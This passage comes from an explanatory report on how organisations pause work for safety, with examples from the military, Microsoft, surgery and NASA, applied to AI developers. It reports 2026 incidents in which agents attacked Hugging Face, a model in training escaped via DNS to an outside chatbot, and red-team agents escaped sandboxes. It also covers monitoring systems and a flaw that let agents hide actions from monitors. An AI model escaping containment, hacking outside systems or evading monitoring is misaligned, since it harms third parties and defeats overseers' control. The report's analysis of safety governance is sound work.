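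This doesn't prove that the stand-down failed, since the rate might have been even higher without it. A fall in accidents would have been just as hard to interpret. Suppose a force averages one serious accident a month, and its commander orders a stand-down after any month with three or more. If the accidents are independent, chance alone will produce such a month about 8% of the time, or roughly once a year. The next month will average one accident even if the stand-down does nothing. The commander will usually see a large improvement and may credit the stand-down. Evaluations that allow for this are hard to find.

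A short pause also can't fix a problem that took years to build up. In August 2017 the head of the US Navy ordered every fleet to pause for a day or so, after two collisions at sea killed 17 sailors in just over two months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the next month that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June. Those crews needed far more than a day to train.

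A one-day pause is long enough to ask people what worries them. In May 2018, after a series of crashes, the US Air Force had its flying and maintenance units stop for a day to discuss risks. Crews complained of too little time for basic flying skills, pressure to accept risk, and a habit of carrying out the mission whatever the circumstances. In these answers, crews were challenging the organisation's goals, so the pause produced some of the information needed for double-loop learning.

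Planned stand-downs are more common in civilian work. Every year since 2014, the American workplace safety regulator has invited construction companies to stop work briefly and talk about falls. Taking part is voluntary, and no accident has to happen first. The organisers can count participants much more easily than prevented falls.

### Microsoft's security halt of 2002

Worms such as Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's software in 2001. In January 2002 Bill Gates told staff in a memo that security should take priority over new features, and in February the company stopped new development of Windows. In July Gates wrote to customers that the halt had covered more than 8,500 engineers. They took training in secure programming, worked out how an attacker might get into each part of the system, and reviewed millions of lines of code. Managers had expected this to take 30 days, but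 it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million.

Windows Server 2003, released the following April, had many services switched off by default so that attackers would have fewer ways in. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005), Steve Lipner and Michael Howard of Microsoft reported that the product had needed fewer than half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000. The comparison is Microsoft's own, and the halt was only one of several differences between the products. The engineers also missed a serious flaw, which Microsoft announced in July 2003. It affected Windows Server 2003 as well as older versions of Windows, and a month later the Blaster worm used it to spread through the older ones.

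Microsoft then made the halt, which had begun as a reaction to worms, a planned part of its schedule. From 2004 it required most of its products to go through a standard security process, which included a shorter "security push" during beta testing. Product teams could allow time for the push before they promised a release date.

### Error budgets

Product teams and safety teams can also agree in advance on a numerical limit at which releases stop. *Site Reliability Engineering* describes how Google does this with an error budget. A service with a target of working 99.9% of the time may fail for the other 0.1%, which is 43.2 minutes in 30 days. Once failures have used up this budget, the team stops releasing new features until the service is back within its target. It can still release urgent repairs and security fixes.

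Suppose the service fails for 20 minutes on day 1, 15 minutes on day 10 and 10 minutes on day 20, and the team adds up downtime over the last 30 days. The total reaches 45 minutes on day 20, so the team freezes releases. On day 31 the first failure drops out of the count, the total falls to 25 minutes, and releases can resume. The freeze has lasted 11 days, and nobody had to argue about when to begin or end it. Developers who want to release more also have a reason to make the service more reliable.

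In this example, however, releases resume because an old failure no longer counts, even if nobody has fixed its cause. The team also counts only the failures it detects, so poor monitoring makes the remaining budget look larger than it is.

An AI developer could use an error budget for small, frequent failures. For example, it might allow 20 blocked attempts by agents to exceed their permissions per million tasks, and stop granting new permissions above that rate. It couldn't reasonably accept a set number of severe events each year, such as break-ins at other companies. For these, it has to set the limit earlier, at a level of capability or a warning sign, and decide beforehand which safeguards would allow work to continue.

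### How people decide to stop work

Many companies give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt an activity they judge unsafe. Jop Havinga, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, studied how people use it and explained his findings in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work. Havinga had spent three months observing people at a water utility, mostly field crews, to see how safety procedures affected their work. He overheard two fairly new workers discussing how often they should stop a job, and later searched his notes and interviews for similar cases.

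Havinga and his co-authors, Kim Bancroft and Drew Rae, counted any decision not to finish a job at that time with the current crew as stopping work. By this definition, workers stopped all the time and often saw it as nothing unusual. They put off a job beside a busy road until the traffic was lighter, or handed it to a bigger team. Safety was usually only part of the reason, and some workers also avoided cutting off people's water at dinner time.

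Workers rarely stopped because of a rule. They disagreed about whether an "authorized spotter" needed a certificate, but they did the job the same way whichever interpretation they held. They also saw little point in stopping to satisfy a procedure if the next crew would face the same conditions. Havinga found only one case in which a rule led directly to a stop, on a job in a rail corridor. The utility's crews needed a spotter from the railway there, and the worker knew the rule by heart.

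This was one utility, and such a broad definition was bound to make stopping look common. Havinga accepts that some stop-work decisions are very hard, but he thinks organisations can avoid many of them by asking how to do the work rather than whether to stop. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a stop-work decision on 27 June 2026, when they advised that the hacking test need not stop. They might have found it easier to recommend moving the test to a clean environment and continuing the next day.

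Even highly trained people often carry on when a clear rule requires them to stop. Airlines generally require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) reported that pilots continued about 97% of unstable approaches. Most of those landings end safely, so pilots come to believe the rule is too strict.

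Toyota makes stopping easier for its factory workers. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. Pulling the cord causes little disruption because the line keeps moving while they work on the problem. The line stops by default if they haven't solved it by the time the car reaches a marked point.

### The surgical time-out

The best evidence on scheduled pauses comes from surgery, where the pauses are very short. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item surgical checklist with three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first cut (the "time-out") and before the patient leaves the operating room. At the time-out, the team confirms the patient's identity, the operation and the body part, and discusses what might go wrong.

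*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after, at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to New Delhi. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

Almost all of Ontario's hospitals then adopted surgical checklists, and the province began to require public reports on their use. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) used health records from 101 of these hospitals to compare 109,341 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with 106,370 in three months afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

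The odds of death in Ontario fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. This is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one as large as the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

One explanation is that the first study overestimated the effect. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have contributed to the result, and staff knew that researchers were watching. Ontario's patients also had a much lower risk of death to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

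The other explanation is that many Ontario teams had the checklist but didn't hold the conversation it calls for. In the eight hospitals, local leaders introduced it with training and feedback. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but the researchers didn't observe any of them. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied medical errors, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the most likely reason for the result was that teams hadn't really used the checklist. He also thought three months was too short for them to learn.

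*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) gives some support to this view. It reports a randomised trial in which surgical units at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The pause probably helps when people use it to talk to one another. An AI developer could easily copy the Ontario version instead, with a compulsory form before each training run and nearly perfect completion rates.

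### OpenAI's pause of July and August

OpenAI paused some research work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. As the company explained on 18 August, it first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code. Staff then examined each job to decide whether it could safely resume.

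On 7 August OpenAI also paused some work on Astra because the model might be rated Critical, though Astra had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI voluntarily told the American government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The main pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. It lasted two weeks and was over by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August, though the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI did not give the start or end date. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on products for customers.

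Staff used the pause to attack OpenAI's own research environments and fix the weaknesses they found. They removed shared services that agents might exploit, reduced permanent access rights and extended monitoring to more jobs. The company moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, which was sensible because stopping safety research would delay the evidence needed to end the pause.

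OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure other than the 20% computing overhead for monitoring. It didn't name the person or body that ordered the pause.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting the new security requirements in place. The company said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It also published a test based on the July attack. Models faced the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and could attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra, although the model might have recognised the test. The result is weak evidence about other models still in training.

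The rule that staff should stop work if they can't dismiss a severe alarm within 30 minutes also dates from this period. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described the stop as automatic, but OpenAI wrote that teams "are expected to" pause. Pilots are also expected to abandon unstable landings, and they don't always do so. Like Toyota's marked point, though, the deadline means that staff who do nothing are breaking the rule.

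### Anthropic's pause

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following incidents reported in late July. Nolan's article mentions one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. If the pause began soon after the incidents, it was already under way when Anthropic said this about its guardrails.

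Anthropic limited the training pause to higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had also stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models. It briefly paused its own hacking tests, then resumed them with new protections, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026). Anthropic's post gave no date for resuming the outside tests. Stopping them was reasonable while the sandboxes were insecure, but for a time it left Anthropic as the main judge of what its unreleased models could do.

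During the pause, staff looked for and repaired holes in the sandboxes. Nolan reported that Anthropic had also built a system that scans a model's actions, blocks apparent attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. By default, the company's computing clusters can no longer send most kinds of traffic to the internet. Anthropic does not seem to have published what the pause cost, who ordered it, or which test the paused training had to pass before it restarted.

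In early April, months before anyone knew about the break-ins, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It told staff that this took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that its "exposure was growing faster than our defenses", partly because it now used so many agents internally. The move was similar to Microsoft's in 2002, but much smaller and without a complete halt to normal work.

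The engineers did not prevent the break-ins, which went unnoticed. The January break-in came before the effort began, but others followed from April. Improving the security of a company's own systems doesn't necessarily protect other people's systems from its models.

### OpenAI's September pause and how it ended

In the DNS escape of 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model in training contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI stopped that model's run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The published descriptions of the pause cover work inside the company and do not mention withdrawing models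 already on sale.

This pause was broader than the one in August. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Confidence is a poor criterion for resuming because outsiders can't check it and it may grow as a deadline approaches.

The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and The Insider's report on the company's November announcements gives the same end date. OpenAI's most advanced training had therefore restarted three weeks before the company said so publicly.

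OpenAI's work during those 11 days was better documented than its work in August. It took its training environments offline and set its own agents to attack them. The agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with one another. They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that agents could not "trivially exploit" any of the routes to the internet while hiding from the monitoring. It cited the fixes and better monitoring and shutdown systems as its reasons for restarting.

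One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its maintainers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw. The pause therefore also benefited people who run other companies' servers.

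No outside body seems to have confirmed before 1 October that the repairs were good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

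In November OpenAI announced Control Room, its system for stopping research jobs. Each job receives an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores permissions instead of checking every request afresh. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests, which is safer than allowing them but means that an outage would stop a lot of harmless work.

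OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Havinga's rail corridor suggests why this may work better than telling staff to be careful: in both cases, staff can't go ahead on their own authority. The value of the requirement depends on how hard it is to get a weak safety case approved, and OpenAI has not published enough safety cases for outsiders to judge that.

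### Halts that only partly resembled the other kinds of pause

Nearly all of these pauses followed an incident. OpenAI's decision of 7 August comes closest to a freeze at a measured limit, the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, and the company acted on preliminary evidence. But OpenAI had not yet settled the safeguards for that level, so it had no predefined way to resume normal work, whereas a team with an error budget knows in advance when work will stop and what will let it resume.

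The September pause began with an alarm on one run. Like a stand-down, it then spread to work that had shown no sign of trouble. Extending it to other runs was right because the DNS flaw might have affected them too, and the later escapes showed that there were more weaknesses to find.

Those escapes suggest that the August pause did more to help OpenAI notice an escape than to prevent one. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research environments, yet a model got out in September, and agents then found more routes. Detection improved much more clearly. OpenAI took about a week to discover its part in the July attack, but its monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes. The two events were very different in scale, so this isn't a strict comparison.

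Restarting jobs one at a time was a good practice in August, and the September pause would have benefited from the same level of detail. OpenAI described the tests and repairs for the September restart but didn't publish a list of conditions that each job had to meet. A company could list these conditions on the first day of a pause, before anyone knows how long they will take to meet, and then say publicly which it had met and which it had dropped.

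Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed something more predictable than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies had not used the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place. OpenAI later addressed part of this second criticism by taking its training environments off the live internet. Pauses are still unpredictable, however, because the next one will depend on an alarm and on how managers interpret it.

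### What a planned stand-down would need

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have publicly committed to regular safety stand-downs. Anthropic's transfer of engineers in April was planned, but it seems to have been a one-off. Its six-week delay to pre-training doesn't qualify either, because delaying one activity doesn't by itself give staff a programme of safety work.

AI developers can pause ordinary work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI largely closed for a week to let employees rest, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Leadership Responds to Meta Offers* (2025). One of its leaders warned staff that Meta would use the week to pressure them to accept job offers. A safety stand-down would also give rivals a chance to recruit staff, but unlike the week off, it would require people to be at work.

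A developer might begin by pausing normal operations for two days every six months, on dates set a year ahead and well away from planned launches. Product managers shouldn't be able to move the dates. The board's safety committee could allow one postponement of up to two weeks, with a written reason. New training runs and release work would stop. Engineers would save the state of existing runs and shut them down, while customer services, monitoring and security teams kept working.

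Staff could spend the first morning of a pause on a pre-mortem of the company's next serious incident. They could then search old alerts for matching signs and compare each agent's access with what it needs. They should also practise stopping work, using a drill in which someone plants a realistic warning in a harmless research job. The drill would test whether the person on call halts the job and how long the decision takes.

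Each job would need a named owner, working monitoring and an explanation for every recent severe alert before it restarted. An internal auditor could check a random sample, and any job that failed would stay off while the others resumed. This would be stricter than the Army's condition in 2023, because completing the programme would not be enough for a job to restart.

The cost would be large but manageable. Holding a two-day stand-down twice a year would take four of roughly 250 working days, or 1.6%. If a company spends $20 billion a year on computing, leaving all its machines idle for two days would waste about $110 million, a little more than Microsoft said it spent on its 2002 pause. The real figure should be much lower, because customers would still be using many of the machines and safety teams could run tests on the rest.

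A regular stand-down could still have full compliance but little effect, as Ontario's checklists did. The developer could test this by copying the Norwegian trial. It would hold the stand-down for different teams in random order, plant similar faults across the company, and compare how many were found by teams that had stopped and teams that had not. Teams would probably be more alert just after their turn, so the comparison should run for several months. If the teams that had stopped found no more faults than the others, the company should change the programme or use the four days for something else.

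## How commercial release cycles affect safety review

A product manager with a launch in the same week would probably ask to postpone the review and use those four days for the launch. The request might be reasonable, since one postponed review rarely causes an accident, but it becomes a problem when a company makes the same exception before every launch.

### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe how companies get stuck in a "capability trap". Output depends on hours worked and on output per hour, which they call capability. Staff who skip maintenance, training and improvement immediately have more hours for production. Capability declines only later, so for a "grace period" the cut seems to have no downside. When output finally drops, managers ask for still more production time, which leaves even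 less for improvement.

Suppose a safety team works 40 hours a week, with 30 spent testing models and 10 spent maintaining its test tools. It completes one useful test per hour of testing. The tools lose 2% of their current productivity each week, and each hour of maintenance restores 0.2% of the original level, so 10 hours keeps them steady. Before a launch, the manager cuts maintenance to two hours a week.

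| Time since the cut | Hours of testing | Useful tests per hour | Useful tests per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it | 30 | 1.00 | 30 |
| First week | 38 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 15 weeks | 38 | 0.79 | 30 |
| 26 weeks | 38 | 0.67 | 26 |
| 52 weeks | 38 | 0.48 | 18 |

If a team cuts upkeep to run more tests, a model that launches within 15 weeks gets more testing, but the next model gets less. After about 33 weeks, the team has lost all the extra tests it gained. Returning to ten hours of upkeep at week 26 would at first reduce output further, from 26 tests a week to 20, so there is never a convenient time to do it.

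Managers can also misjudge why pressure raises output. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers want six more hours of productive work per person each week. Staff find two by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting back on training and improvement. Managers see all six and conclude that people had been slacking, so they overestimate the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three. Employees help to hide the resulting problems. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed known defects and hoped that somebody else's would come out first.

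The theory rests on more than a dozen case studies, mostly of manufacturing and product development. *The Capability Trap* extends it to a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis and to American health care. The theory probably applies to safety testing too, where the decline would be harder to see than a drop in the number of parts a factory makes, because an outdated test suite may still produce plenty of passes.

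### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a more general drift towards accidents in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, work takes place within three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, overworked staff and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and employees push it away from overload, and together they tend to push it towards an accident. They hear about costs and workload every day but may discover the limit of safe work only by crossing it. Extra safeguards can make that limit harder to see, because people who skip one notice no harm while the others still work.

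In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how people's idea of a safe limit can change. Before the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, hot gas had repeatedly damaged the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but engineers investigated it, found reasons to think the seals would hold, and came to accept more of it as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, so enforcing those rules more strictly would not have saved the crew.

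An AI developer can drift by giving testers a little less time before each launch. Its staff can also normalise agents' escapes from a sandbox, seeing them so often that they stop reporting them.

Both ideas are easier to apply after an accident than before one, since all organisations change their practices and most changes do no harm. A developer could make the ideas more useful by writing down its current practice, such as giving outside testers four weeks, and requiring a named manager to sign off on any departure from it. The developer could then count the departures once a year.

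### The race model

Competition can push a company in the same direction even if it manages its time well. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner then avoids disaster with probability *s*.

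A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader, whose safety level is *s*, is ahead of the next team by Δ. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The follower does better by overtaking whenever *s* exceeds Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety level no higher than that. With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and disaster follows 80% of the time. If enmity were 0.25, the risk would fall to 20%.

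Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams to an AI race usually makes it more dangerous, because the gap between the best two teams shrinks. They also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and others' capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has a reason to cut back on safety.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one prize, that safety always slows a team down, and that nobody can make an agreement. They also assume that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, the risk falls on the unsafe developer, which may lose its gains while its rivals carry on. The attack on Hugging Face fits neither assumption, because much of the damage fell on a company that had no part in the test.

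Later models differ on whether the risk of a worse disaster would make companies slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms race however large the catastrophe is, because waiting does little to protect a firm from a rival's mistake. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and higher risk makes them more likely to slow down. The effect of risk therefore depends largely on whether a company can still respond after seeing what its rival does.

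### Columbia and the launch date for Node 2

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* shows how a date can affect a safety review without anyone ordering the reviewers to lower their standards. During launch on 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

Before the Columbia accident, NASA was trying to launch Node 2, a part of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. According to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, NASA had agreed the date with Congress in 2001 to calm concerns about a project that was late and over budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement". In a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), the board wrote that the White House and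 Congress had put NASA "on probation", and that managers "brushed aside" suggestions that the date would be hard to meet.

Foam had been hitting shuttles since the programme began. The design did not permit it, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of *Atlantis*'s booster rockets. Managers did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have required them to resolve the problem before flying again. Instead they asked for an explanation, and eventually moved the deadline for it to a date after *Columbia*'s planned return.

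While the space shuttle *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers stopped the request. The manager who chaired the mission's main meetings was also due to help prepare the next launch, which foam damage could have delayed. The accident investigation board found that managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe. Instead, engineers had to prove it was unsafe, which they couldn't do without the pictures.

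Schedule pressure was one of several causes of the Columbia accident. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003) also lists politics, budgets and managerial complacency. The board said only that the Node 2 launch date may well have influenced how managers handled the foam, and people at NASA had begun to accept foam strikes years before anyone set that date. The date probably made it harder to ask again whether the strikes were dangerous. NASA faced this pressure without shareholders or a product to sell, so an AI developer can't remove it simply by becoming a non-profit.

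### What AI developers have disclosed

Several AI developers have released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. This is the firmest evidence about developers, because anyone can check the publication dates.

| Model or product | Public release | Safety document | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 3 weeks |
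| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | 3 weeks |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |

OpenAI published no separate system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google said its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, though the public could use it. A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late, but until the document appears, outsiders can't tell whether they were. California's Senate Bill 53 has since dealt with most of this problem by requiring frontier developers to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model.

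Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* quotes Jan Leike's public statement on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat". Leike had led a safety team and knew how the company divided its resources, though he was also explaining why he had quit. METR disclosed in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time, with access about three weeks before release, and thought that more effort might have revealed greater abilities.

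OpenAI admitted it was wrong to launch the flattering GPT-4o update, which suggests haste. Kolter's testimony about two requested delays is evidence against that.

### What anonymous sources have reported

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. An unnamed source said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testing had lasted nine days and that staff had worked 20-hour days to finish before a Google event. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

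This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that more than 100 outsiders tested GPT-4o over several months, but both may be true because outside red-teaming and the tests for catastrophic risk were separate. OpenAI also kept testing the model's voice features after May, before releasing them widely.

The Journal's sources said a later analysis had found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The system card, published in August, rated the model just inside the "medium" level for persuasion. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models, so GPT-4o qualified on the published rating, though the hurried process may have missed something.

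In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with months previously. One former tester of GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers of o3 reportedly had less than a week, which is broadly consistent with METR's public complaint. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

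Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 did well against ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, he told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT, partly by making better use of signals from users. Such signals had helped make GPT-4o flatter people eight months earlier. The Journal also reported that executives had refused some employees' requests for more time to improve GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December. OpenAI's Fidji Simo said the code red had helped with the model but was not why it came out that week. The requests concerned the model's quality, so the episode is evidence of haste but only indirect evidence of weaker safety review.

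In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August 2026, state attorneys general (2026) repeated press reports, based on people familiar with the company's training, that OpenAI ran several fast evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The same sources said that somebody had disconnected monitoring during some earlier tests. Appearing in an official letter doesn't make these anonymous claims more reliable. The claim about keeping up with the data is still worth checking, because faster tests produce a safety review only if people have time to read the results.

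### Safety promises that depend on competitors

Companies' safety policies also take competition into account. OpenAI's policy lets it relax its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system. The purpose is sensible, because one company's caution may achieve little if the same danger is already available elsewhere. OpenAI promises to remain stricter than the rival, but this requires little of it if the rival has almost no safeguards.

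Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy required it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for a more capable model. TIME reported that under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it considers itself the leader in the AI race and also sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to change its commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones, but accepted that it was responsible for giving people a different impression. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. Anthropic added in its announcement that some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and that defining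 them so that they were easy to meet would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on the old promises. Critics also worried about the loss of a firm limit. Chris Painter of METR warned in TIME that danger might now rise gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. A promise to pause is also most useful when keeping it would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached.

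The race model supports Anthropic's argument less than one might expect. If the team in second place drops out, the leader's advantage over the next team grows, so the leader can be more careful. Anthropic's argument therefore also depends on the assumption that the companies left in front would be less careful than Anthropic, or would become so without its influence. That may be true, but any company in a race has a motive to believe it.

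Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026, though no pledge required it. It did so in response to incidents, whereas the old pledge was about stopping before an incident happened.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026, the state's Attorney General alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He alleges that OpenAI repeatedly went ahead with tests despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models, and that it deliberately left out protections during experiments while assuring the public that it had strict controls. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications.

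In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models since the Hugging Face attack (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new reporting framework, and said the company would continue to work with the attorney general.

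No court has ruled on the claims. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI itself reported the 80 or so losses of control, and nobody has confirmed that they were 80 separate attacks.

The allegation about culture will be harder to prove than the security failures, most of which OpenAI has itself described. Poor monitoring and bad communication between teams could produce the same failures in a company under no commercial pressure. The state would have a much stronger case if it could show that somebody rejected a delay because of a launch or a competitor. The restart of the hacking tests on 7 July is an obvious place to look, since OpenAI hasn't published who approved it or why.

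The state is seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against both named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, but the court could count violations in other ways that produce a far higher figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged conduct and to obey a court order on its practices. Either could affect a release schedule more than the fines would.

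The Florida Attorney General makes a more direct claim about launch dates, alleging that OpenAI and Altman put speed to market ahead of users' safety. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state claims that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o to beat Google and that Altman personally overruled safety staff. It also claims that safety work received 1–2% of the company's computing power, although OpenAI had promised 20%. These too are allegations, and they overlap with earlier press reports, so they don't count as separate confirmation until the state produces its evidence.

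### Why a shorter review may still be a good one

OpenAI's defence of automated tests has merit. The number of days a review takes is a poor measure of its quality, because a program can do overnight what once took a team of people a month, and can repeat the test on every version of a model.

To estimate how many faults a review has missed, a developer could have people and automated tests examine the same model separately. Suppose the automated tests find 30 faults and the people find 20, with 15 faults on both lists. If the methods are independent and all faults are equally easy to find, the total is about 30 × 20/15, or 40. The two methods have found 35 different faults, so about five remain. If only five faults were on both lists, the estimated total would be 120, with about 75 still to find. If both methods tend to miss the same faults, the estimate will be too low, but it would still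 be more informative than a debate about how long the review should take.

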